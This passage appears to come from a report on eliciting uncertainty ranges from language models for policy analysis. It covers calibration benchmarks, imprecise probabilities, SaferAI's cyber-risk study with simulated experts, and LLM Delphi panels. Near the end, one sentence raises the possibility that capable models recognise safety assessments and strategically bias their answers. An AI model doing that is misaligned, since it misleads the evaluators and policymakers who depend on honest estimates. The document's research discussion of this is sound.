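Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models neglect the tails of a distribution, the unlikely values at either end. In their account, a model considers only a slice of the possible values when it answers a question, and the slice falls in a different place each time. When asked for a 99% range, the model gives the middle 99% of that slice.

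Suppose the slice contains 65% of the total probability. A 99% range then covers about 64% (0.99 × 65%), and a 90% range covers about 59%. Coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever range is requested. GPT-4o-mini's results roughly fit this pattern, but Epstein and colleagues devised the explanation to account for such results and offer it as a hypothesis.

The hypothesis does imply a remedy. Because the slice moves, an analyst could ask for the same 99% range many times, then take a very low percentile of the lower ends and a very high percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis is true, the result approaches the correct range as the number of repetitions grows. They do not test the method on a model, and it would fail if the model returned the same narrow range every time.

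Another experiment in the paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges left out uncertainty that its token probabilities contained. The researchers asked the model for a single power of ten, read the probabilities of the alternative numbers, and built a range from the most probable ones. Coverage rose to 85% at the 90% level, 89% at the 95% level and 90% at the 99% level. The Winkler score improved at the two higher levels but worsened from 28 to 33 at the 90% level.

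### Newer models

Larger and newer models do not reliably avoid the problem. Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% ranges around 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. They had calculated most of the statistics from raw data so that the models could not recall a published figure. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, GPT-5.2 reached 20% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10%. Giving the models more time to reason had no consistent effect on these rates.

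The models also tended to guess too low on questions from a US health survey, where their median estimate was 18% and the median true value was 40%. Widening a range around an estimate that is far too low can restore coverage, but the wider range will also include many values that a better-informed analyst would rule out. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a similar test with 178 statistics, found that models' estimates were often no better than those from a handful of samples, but were still more useful as a starting point for further data than no prior information.

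Models did better on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave eleven models a searchable collection of news articles and asked for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about later events. Coverage was 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, and 75% for GPT-5.4. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68%, so an analyst should name one. Three slightly older models gave wider ranges when the requested confidence rose from 80% to 95%, unlike GPT-4o-mini in FermiEval, but the ranges widened too little.

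The best results so far come from questions close to policy. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the registered plans of economic studies, most of them randomized trials, and asked what effects the studies would find. The studies' results came out after the models' training data ended. For five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, the 80% ranges contained the reported effect 75% to 83% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, fell clearly short, at 65%.

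Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors in Vivalt's study, so their width helped show which forecasts to trust. If an official picked the most promising tenth of the effects by the top of each range instead of by the average forecast, 21% to 40% of the selection would be different. Some of that difference comes from statistical noise in small trials rather than doubt about the intervention itself.

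Several features may have made Vivalt's task easier. An 80% range depends less on the tails than a 99% range, the models had a detailed plan of each study, and most of the effects were small. Coverage can differ widely between tasks for the same model. In one of Qin and Andriushchenko's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges contained 65% to 73% of the true values, depending on how much it reasoned, while in Hobor and colleagues' study its 95% ranges contained only 43%. A ministry therefore can't assume that a model with good coverage on one kind of question will have good coverage on another.

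### A range for a quantity and a range for a probability

All of these tests concern ranges for quantities. The town with the flood barrier could also ask for a 90% range for the damage a flood would do. A model needs only a single distribution over dollar amounts to produce that range, and after a flood the town could check whether the damage fell inside it.

A range of 2% to 30% for the probability of the flood is different because it expresses second-order uncertainty. Neither a flood nor a decade without one would show whether the range was right. The theorem that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler draw on also rules out a counterpart to the Winkler score for such ranges.

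Some of Hobor and colleagues' questions come close to asking for a range around a probability. They asked, for example, what percentage of people from Germany are extremely conscientious. A survey can measure this percentage, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen German in the survey is extremely conscientious. Researchers can therefore compare a model's range with the true probability. The poor coverage in that study is a reason for caution about ranges for flood probabilities, which no survey can measure.

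### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Yang and colleagues ask the model directly for probability ranges. Their prompt defines an answer's lower probability as "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct". The upper probability is the largest one the model considers "defensible".

A program then adds up the lower probabilities of all the answers and repeats the request if the total exceeds 1. If a model gave lower probabilities of 70% for England and 60% for Wales, no probability distribution could satisfy both. The upper probabilities should add up to at least 1 for a similar reason, but the program doesn't check this because the researchers' measure of uncertainty over several answers uses only the lower probabilities.

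The check detects contradictions but not bad judgment. A model would pass if it always answered "0% to 100%", or if it always assigned exactly 50% to each of two answers.

The measure of imprecision for one answer is the upper probability minus the lower. The three experts on the new ship put the chance of a fire at 1% to 25%, so their imprecision is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If a model gave the ferry accident a range of 9% to 11%, its imprecision would be 0.02, even though both estimates average 10%.

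With several possible answers, the full measure looks at every combination of them and finds the one whose probability has the widest range. Ten answers have 1,024 combinations, so Yang and colleagues use a simpler upper limit:

imprecision ≤ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

For the ship, the lower probabilities are 1% for a fire and 75% for no fire, so the limit is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, the same as before. With more than two possible answers, the limit can overstate the disagreement. For example, three experts might consider three possible causes of a fire, with each expert ruling out a different cause and giving the other two 50% each. Every cause has a lower probability of zero, so the limit is 1, the same as if nobody knew anything. Yet no single cause or pair of causes has a range wider than 0.5.

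### Betting prices for ambiguous questions

A separate prompt measures first-order uncertainty, which in this study comes from the question itself. It uses de Finetti's idea of probabilities as betting prices. For each answer, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is correct, and the prices must add up to exactly $1. The prompt also tells the model to consider different reasonable interpretations of the question.

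The program converts the prices into entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For prices p in dollars, entropy is −Σ p × log p. With base-2 logarithms, prices of 50 cents each for England and Wales give an entropy of 1, while prices of 97 cents and 3 cents give about 0.19.

De Finetti's argument that prices should add up to $1 applies when exactly one ticket can win. In the cricket example both answers are correct, so both tickets should pay out and each could be worth nearly $1. It makes more sense to read each price as how often a well-informed person would give that answer than as the value of a real bet.

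### Changing the noise and the evidence separately

With ordinary questions, nobody knows how much of each kind of uncertainty a model ought to report. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a puzzle in which they controlled both kinds. The model, GPT-5-mini, was given examples of words transformed by a hidden rule and had to apply the rule to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter of the word to the front, which turns APPLE into RNCCY. Some letters in the examples were randomly put in lower case, so APPLE could also become RnCCy.

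The random lower-case letters created the first-order uncertainty, since a model could not predict them from any number of examples. The researchers accepted any mixture of upper and lower case as correct. The number of examples controlled the second-order uncertainty, because more examples should let a model infer the rule more accurately.

In the first part of the experiment, the model always saw 80 examples while the chance of a lower-case letter rose from 0 to 50%. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty implied by a plain statement of confidence both rose steadily. The imprecision of the probability ranges stayed almost flat, as it should have, because the amount of evidence about the rule had not changed.

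The researchers then fixed the chance of a lower-case letter at 25% and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer mistakes, and its ranges narrowed at about the same pace. Its plain confidence did not improve in step with its accuracy.

This result is the study's best evidence that a prompt can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the researchers knew what the right pattern was. The ferry and ship cases require the same distinction but are much harder. The puzzle has one hidden rule and a steady supply of relevant examples, while experts assessing the ship may disagree about which evidence is relevant.

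### Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The tests on real questions used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro collection and factual questions from MAQA and AmbigQA. On questions with one correct answer, Yang and colleagues checked whether each uncertainty score was higher when the model was wrong. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones gives 1.

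The table compares plain confidence with three ways of obtaining imprecise probabilities. The researchers asked the model for a range. They also asked it five times for a single probability and took the lowest and highest values. Finally, they asked for "possibility" scores, which rate how plausible an answer and its alternatives are and do not have to add up to 1.

| Model and questions | Plain confidence | Stated range | Five repeated answers | Possibility score |
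|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

Asking GPT-5 for a range made almost no difference. The two small gains and the small loss are within the variation between repeated runs. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a range improved the measure by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three sets.

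In six comparisons, plain confidence beat the range once, the five repeated answers once and the possibility score three times. Another simple method, asking GPT-5 for its four most likely answers and using only its confidence in the top one, scored about 0.87 on the exam questions, slightly better than the range. The stated range still had the best average rank of the ten methods compared, and it cost about as much as asking for plain confidence.

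These scores depend only on how a method ranks the answers. If a model doubled the width of all its ranges, its AUROC would stay the same. The results therefore show that wider ranges are a fairly good sign of a wrong answer, but they don't show whether a range of 20% to 40% should have been 10% to 60%.

The researchers also compared the scores with a proxy for the correct distribution of answers, based on how often each answer appears alongside the question in a large body of text. The range-based scores followed the models' distance from this proxy more closely than plain confidence did. But, as Wagner and Abend's banana example shows, how often people write something can be a poor guide to how often it is true.

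The betting prices did best with both models on the separate task of recognizing ambiguous questions, beating even a prompt that asked directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

The questions in FermiEval and in Yang and colleagues' study came from a school competition, letter puzzles, exams and trivia. None were policy questions, and the researchers had an answer to each. A policy analyst has to estimate the probability of something that has not happened, often with no agreed list of outcomes, and then recommend what to do about it.

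### Which answers the models chose

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model's ranges could explain its choice of answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a range of 35% to 50% and answer B a range of 20% to 70%. It would choose A under maximin, which selects the highest lower bound, and B under maximax, which selects the highest upper bound. It would also choose B if it compared midpoints, which are 45% for B and 42.5% for A.

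On AmbigQA, the models' choices matched the maximin rule most often. They matched three other rules less often: maximax, choosing the answer with the highest single probability, and a Bayesian rule that averaged the probabilities over several clarifications of the question.

This match does not establish that the models choose cautiously. A model may pick an answer first and then, when asked to assess it, put a high lower bound on its probability. All wrong answers to the trivia questions were also equally bad, while the two possible mistakes in the flood-barrier decision have very different consequences. The match therefore can't be used to predict which option a model would recommend to the town.

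### Credal decoding

A model's stated range may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. In August 2026, Manchingal and colleagues proposed taking the range from the model's output probabilities instead of its words. They train five small add-ons for one base model, using the same data but different settings. The lowest and highest probabilities that the five resulting variants assign to an answer become that answer's lower and upper probabilities.

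The method then applies interval dominance. It gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If A's range is 55% to 80% and B's is 10% to 30%, the method returns A. If B's range extends to 60%, it returns both. The analyst doesn't have to choose a confidence threshold.

For multiple-choice questions, the variants only need to assign probabilities to the options. Open questions have no fixed list of answers, so the researchers developed credal decoding to build a list. It extends many partial answers one token at a time and drops any that can no longer become more probable than a finished answer. Suppose all five variants give the finished answer "Paris" a probability of at least 40%, and none gives a partial answer beginning "Lyon" more than 30%. No answer that starts with "Lyon" can be more probable than "Paris", so the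 method stops extending "Lyon".

The variants don't write out every possible answer. If one variant's finished answers have a total probability of 90%, the method adds the missing 10% to that variant's figure for every answer before it calculates the upper probabilities. Accounting for unwritten answers can therefore lower the method's confidence but never raise it. The method also merges two answers if all five variants classify them as having the same meaning, so differences in spelling or capitalization don't count as disagreement.

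Manchingal and colleagues tested this on three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The method gave a single answer to 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. It gave a single answer to 31% to 48% of questions about a written passage. This fell to between 4% and 8% when the researchers swapped the passage for an unrelated one that didn't support an answer.

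Much of the benefit came from having five variants, whether the method kept their probabilities separate or averaged them. The researchers let each method skip the 20% of questions it was least sure about. On one set of questions about a passage, Gemma's accuracy was 85.0% with the ranges and 84.5% with the average of the same five variants. On another set with passages, the average did slightly better, at 92.0% to 91.5%. The largest gains from the ranges, about 8 percentage points, were on one question set for Llama and one for Qwen.

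The five variants also share a base model, so they can all make the same mistake. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges tend to be too narrow. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial models, and the tests covered only short answers.

A further difficulty for policy work is that the probabilities describe which words the variants would write, so Wagner and Abend's objection to token probabilities applies to all five. If every variant confidently answered "no" when asked whether the town will flood, the town would still not know whether the chance of a flood is above 10%.

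## Human and simulated experts in a cyber-risk study

A risk analysis often multiplies many uncertain estimates, and the range of the result depends on how the analyst combines them. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, tried to carry uncertainty through such a calculation for cybercrime, using both human and simulated experts. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al.), estimated how much AI could increase the damage from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

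Simulated experts estimated the effect of AI for all nine scenarios, but human experts did so for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Both groups answered the same questions for that scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly.

### Four factors

Each scenario has its own risk model, which multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

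In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. An attack has several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of the steps. Experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 25% give the 5% in this example.

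The researchers first set a baseline for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI. They used incident reports and other historical data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of this review. The researchers warned one reviewer that a model might contain false values and altered three of its twelve probabilities. The reviewer questioned all three. The researchers had changed one best guess from 50% (range 20% to 90%) to 85% (range 60% to 95%), and the reviewer suggested 60% (range 40% to 80%). That is closer to the original best guess, but the range is much narrower than the original range. A reviewer who can spot a wrong best guess may still not know how wide the range should be.

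To add AI to the risk model, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They described a hypothetical AI model by the hardest task it could reliably solve, and asked what each factor would be if attackers had access to it. The main results cover two levels of capability, "state of the art" (the best AI models of late 2025) and "saturated" (a hypothetical model that can solve every task in both benchmarks).

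### Nine human experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten factors and each benchmark supplied five levels of difficulty, so an expert could face 50 estimates in each round. Every estimate required four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value

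An expert might give a best guess of 60 groups attempting such attacks, a range of 20 to 200, and 80% confidence in that range. FermiEval instead fixed the confidence level and asked for a matching range. The SaferAI questions follow an established elicitation procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), whose developers found that letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence.

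After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The experts then gave a second set of estimates, but did not have to change their answers or agree with the group. According to SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

### Five personas on one model

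Simulated experts are much cheaper than human ones, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a later study of the same idea, uses them partly for that reason. SaferAI's simulated experts were five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One profile, for example, describes someone who has led authorized test attacks on large companies and concentrates on what works in practice. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helped write the profiles.

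The prompts first ask the model to analyze a benchmark task and work out what else an AI model that can solve it could do. They then ask for the lowest and highest plausible values, a check of whether the estimate makes sense, and finally a best guess, a range and a confidence level. They also tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past.

The five personas each answered once, without discussion. The researchers had tried combining the answers and running a second round, but this did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. The simulated study kept the questions but left out the exchange of arguments through which experts in a Delphi study can learn from one another between rounds. One human expert checked all of the simulated estimates for implausible values.

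### From a best guess to a distribution

A program then turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities it used the Beta distribution. For quantities such as the number of actors it used the PERT distribution, a version of the Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b instead of from 0 to 1. The best guess m becomes the peak of the curve, because experts asked for a best guess tend to give the value they consider most likely. The mean is:

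mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The program chooses a and b so that the curve matches the expert's stated confidence. If an expert is only 80% sure that the number of groups is between 20 and 200, the curve has to extend beyond that range. If two experts give the same range and best guess but different confidence, their curves can therefore have different means.

Multiplying best guesses can badly underestimate the total. Suppose three independent quantities each have a best guess of 10, a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 100. The best guesses multiply to 1,000. Each quantity has a mean of (2 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.7, and the three means multiply to about 13,000. An analyst who kept only the best guesses would underestimate the total by a factor of about 13, even if every expert had answered perfectly.

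### Drawing every factor from the same expert

To combine the factors, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

1. Choose one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible figure for expected annual damage.
4. Repeat, and collect the results.

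Taking all of the values in a draw from one expert affects the result. Suppose one expert puts each of two factors at 0.1, and another puts both at 0.5. The product is 0.01 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second, so the mean product is 0.13. If the program chose an expert separately for each factor, half of the draws would combine 0.1 with 0.5 to give 0.05, a result that neither expert believes. The mean would fall to 0.09, the same as averaging each factor first and multiplying 0.3 by 0.3.

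The gap grows with the number of factors. With four factors, the mean product is about 0.031 if each draw uses one expert and 0.008 if each draw mixes experts.

Mixing experts' estimates can also make the result too high. Suppose one expert expects many attackers with little skill and puts the two factors at 0.5 and 0.1, while another expects a few skilled attackers and puts them at 0.1 and 0.5. Both get a product of 0.05. Averaging each factor first would again give 0.09, a higher risk than either expert estimated.

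The simulation keeps each expert's estimates together but treats the uncertainties within one expert's answers as independent. This can miss shared uncertainty. For example, an expert may think that two factors are both 0.1 if AI is of little use to attackers and both 0.5 if it is very useful, with each case equally likely. That expert's mean product is 0.13, but independent draws would give 0.09. Asking about every factor at the same level of AI capability removes some of this shared uncertainty, though an expert may still be unsure what that level would mean in a real attack.

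Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the assumption of independence is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modeling the dependence between factors would require many more estimates, since five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

### A range for the average year

The simulation produces a distribution over expected annual damage. If 5% of the draws are above $40 million, the model gives a 5% chance that average annual damage is above $40 million. This is easy to misread as a prediction that damage will exceed $40 million in one year out of 20. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues explain that all of the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about the factors, not ordinary variation from year to year.

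The distribution therefore represents second-order uncertainty but leaves out much of the first-order kind. An insurer that has to survive a bad year would need both. The December report acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

The method paper also considers imprecise probabilities, including networks built from credal sets. According to the paper, these represent ranges of belief cleanly but the calculations can be demanding, and the researchers chose ordinary Bayesian networks instead. Those networks give every expert equal weight and produce one overall distribution. Since each draw belongs to a single expert, an analyst could also calculate a separate mean for each of the nine experts in the ransomware scenario. The smallest and largest means would be the lower and upper expected damage.

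### Where the two groups differed

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities differed much more and were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

Differences in single factors compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated estimates for actors, attempts and damage were each half as large as the human ones, total damage would be one-eighth as large. Even small differences in probabilities can matter if they all go in the same direction. In an attack with seven steps, estimates that were 6% too low at every step would make the chance of success about 35% too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

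The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that this agreement could be genuine or that the personas may have been too similar. Like Manchingal and colleagues' five variants, the personas share one underlying model and can all make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned about cybercrime in different jobs.

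Some of the simulated answers were also inconsistent. An AI model that can solve harder tasks should be at least as useful to attackers, but for some factors the simulated experts gave a lower estimate at a higher level of capability. The human experts' estimates of total damage rose steadily with capability. This may be because the humans saw all of the tasks together, which encouraged them to put their answers in order. Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer at every level for one factor.

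The researchers also checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as might be expected of experts who know their colleagues disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. The simulated experts were, on average, less consistent in how they applied uncertainty. The correlation measures coherence rather than accuracy, since an expert with better information might be right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's, and the whole group might be wrong.

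### Human uncertainty grew with AI capability

Evidence about existing AI models is limited, and there is even less about models that nobody has built. Uncertainty should therefore grow as the questions move from attacks without AI, to attacks with 2025 models, to attacks with a hypothetical model that solves every task.

The human experts' estimates followed this pattern. Murray and colleagues compared the shapes of the distributions for total damage after subtracting the median from each and dividing by the width of its middle half, so that a group would not appear more uncertain just because its figures were larger. The human distributions had heavier tails at each higher level of capability, with more probability on values far from the middle. A minority of very high draws pulled the human mean for total damage above the middle half of the distribution, so more than three-quarters of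 the draws were below the mean.

The simulated experts' distributions did not show this pattern. Their uncertainty was similar at all three levels and lowest for the AI models of 2025. In Yang and colleagues' letter puzzle, GPT-5-mini's ranges did widen when it had fewer examples to learn from, but the number of examples was visible to the model. In the SaferAI study, the model would have had to infer that evidence from current AI models is a poor guide to a much more capable one.

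Nobody knows the true damage at the saturated level, so the comparison does not show which group was better calibrated. The human experts' heavier tails may be a reasonable response to limited evidence, or a few experts may have chosen extreme upper limits. Either way, a reader who saw only the simulated estimates would not learn that the human experts were much less sure about future AI than about current AI.

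### How a narrow range can lower the estimated risk

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models estimated that 2025-level AI would reduce expected damage. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools could hinder attackers. Another was that some baseline estimates had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts often replaced them with much narrower, more symmetrical ranges, even though the prompts included the baseline ranges.

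The PERT formula shows how this can reverse a result. In this invented example, the quantity is the number of attackers:

| Estimate | Minimum | Best guess | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 2 | 10 | 100 | 23.7 |
| With AI, narrower range | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12.7 |
| With AI, baseline range | 2 | 12 | 100 | 25.0 |

The simulated expert believes that AI will attract more attackers and raises the best guess from 10 to 12. This would raise the mean from 23.7 to 25 if the range stayed the same, but with the narrower range the mean falls by 46%, to 12.7, even though the expert gives no reason to think that AI reduces the number of attackers.

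Here, losing second-order uncertainty changes the estimate itself, because the mean depends on the maximum.

A careless upper limit can also dominate the result. If the baseline maximum were 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise from 23.7 to 173.7. The mean also depends on the choice of curve. A triangular distribution, another common choice for three-point estimates, has a mean of (a + m + b) / 3, which gives 37.3 instead of 23.7 for the original baseline numbers.

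The problem is worse when the two sides of a comparison come from different sources. In this study, the baseline ranges came from historical data and human review, while the ranges with AI came from a language model. Part of the difference between them may reflect how wide each source tends to make its ranges. An analyst could test for this by asking the simulated experts to estimate the baseline and checking whether their ranges are too narrow even when the question doesn't involve AI.

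### Extreme losses and missing mechanisms

Even the human ranges probably leave out some of the risk. The questions are about uncertainty in an average, and rare disasters can account for much of an average. If 999 attacks each cost $100,000 and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, or 11 times the cost of a typical attack. An expert who thinks mainly about typical attacks will give a figure that is far too low. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to be distributed this way and recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

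The ranges also depend on the risk model having the right structure. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate. Attackers may make many more attempts once attacks become profitable, for example, and defenders may spend more on security as losses rise. The SaferAI models hold defenses constant. The critic added that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and asking only narrow questions hides that disagreement.

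The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked for a total may each imagine a different kind of attack. They also want to know which factors contribute most to the damage, which a single total would not show. They accepted that the model's lack of feedback between attackers and defenders was a serious weakness, and said they would like to use both methods and compare the results. A wide gap between the two totals would indicate uncertainty that no expert's range for a single factor could include.

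### Using the results

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They describe the nine human experts as a small convenience sample, people who were available and willing but not selected to be representative. They tested the simulated experts against humans on only one scenario, and nobody has checked the risk models against real incidents. They suggest the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first.

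Comparisons are safer than exact figures, but narrow ranges can still distort them. In two scenarios, the simulated experts already expected unreliable AI tools to reduce risk, and narrow ranges made that reduction larger. Narrow ranges could also change how an agency ranks the nine scenarios. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities in the other scenarios as they did in the ransomware one, the models may underestimate total damage in every scenario.

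Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. Most of the newer models in Vivalt's test of economic forecasts gave ranges that contained the true value about as often as they should. SaferAI has released the code for its simulated experts, so other researchers can check whether newer models still give overly narrow ranges when they estimate cyber risk.

Jackson and colleagues asked what it would take to trust simulated experts more generally. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and has several co-authors from SaferAI, so it is not an independent review. Some participants were concerned about how little evidence supports simulated experts, but interest in testing them was also strong, because few people understand both AI and a particular area of risk. Jackson and colleagues describe calibration against real outcomes as unresolved. Human groups also disagree with one another,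 so an estimate that matches one group's may still be wrong.

More capable AI models may recognize when they are taking part in an assessment of the dangers of AI, which could bias their answers, possibly for strategic reasons. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a simulated expert's judgment than a human's, even if it is equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight, and they prioritize comparisons between language models over comparisons between prompts.

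Catastrophic attacks are too rare, and their causes too uncertain, to fully test either kind of expert. The paper instead proposes testing parts of a risk model with controlled experiments. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI model helps novices complete one step and compare the result with the experts' estimates for that step. If the experts recorded their ranges beforehand, the experiment could also test whether those ranges were wide enough.

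## Language-model panels that repeat expert surveys

SaferAI's simulated experts each answered alone, so the study could not show what happens when such experts see one another's estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this in *Scalable Delphi* by running complete Delphi studies in which language models gave estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revised their estimates. The panels ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, and repeated three surveys of human experts. Two were about cyberattacks, including SaferAI's ransomware survey, and one was about melting ice sheets.

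### How Delphi rounds narrow a range

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization that worked for the air force. In an early study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360, and the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.

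The Delphi method was meant to produce this narrowing. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the goal as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The procedure also puts more pressure on some panelists than on others. In the version that *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes, only people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group have to defend or reconsider them.

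In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on questions with known answers. Students estimated, for example, how many telephones Africa had in 1965. They then saw the median and the middle half of the group's answers, and estimated again. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The spread of answers shrank much more than the error did. How much a student changed an answer depended mostly on its distance from the group's median and only slightly on its distance from the truth.

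In the first round, before the feedback, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, although the spread was a poor guide to the error on any single question. In the second round, a given spread went with a larger error, so someone who saw only the final answers would have expected the group to be more accurate than it was.

Even the first-round spread left out much of the students' uncertainty. In two experiments, Dalkey asked students to give, for each question, the values they thought the true answer had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. He combined these into one distribution for the group, which was on average three times as wide as the spread of single estimates.

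### Five panelists and a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz use two rounds:

1. Each of five panelists reads a persona, a description of the scenario and the background evidence, then gives an estimate and a short explanation.
2. A mediator, which is also a language model, reads the anonymous answers and summarizes where the panel agrees and disagrees. Its instructions forbid it to recommend a value.
3. Each panelist reads the summary and either revises the estimate or confirms it, with a brief reason.

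For the cyber surveys, the researchers adapted SaferAI's personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They wrote new ones for the ice-sheet panel, including a computer modeler who "widens intervals for structural uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether the ice models have the right form. Some of the width of that panel's ranges may come from this persona description.

The GPT-5.1 panel completed the ransomware survey in 11 minutes for $11, against eight weeks and $10,000 for SaferAI's human panel.

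### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Nobody knows how many criminal groups a future AI model would attract to ransomware, so Lorenz and Fritz set conditions that any reliable method of estimating such numbers would have to meet. The method must be accurate and well calibrated on related questions with known answers, and its estimates must improve when it gets more relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because the experts do not know the true values either.

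The questions with known answers came from three cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. In one version, the panel received only anonymous numbers. One panelist predicted 32.5% by filling a gap in the rates, which rose in steps of 2.5 to 5 percentage points. When the panel also received descriptions of the agents, the same panelist compared the hidden agent with stronger and weaker ones and predicted about 30%.

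Across the three benchmarks, the two models' predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The estimates improved as the panels received more evidence. Memorization does not explain the accuracy on Cybench, the oldest benchmark. When the researchers asked for its published scores without showing any other results, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

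The panelists' single-number predictions were well calibrated, but their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Readers therefore could not rely on the ranges to show how far off an individual prediction might be.

The good results are less likely to carry over to policy questions than the problem of overly narrow ranges, because predicting a missing score from a list of similar scores is easier than predicting what criminals will do with an AI model that does not exist. If a panel's ranges are too narrow on the easier task, an analyst has little reason to expect them to be wide enough on the harder one.

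### Personas and base models

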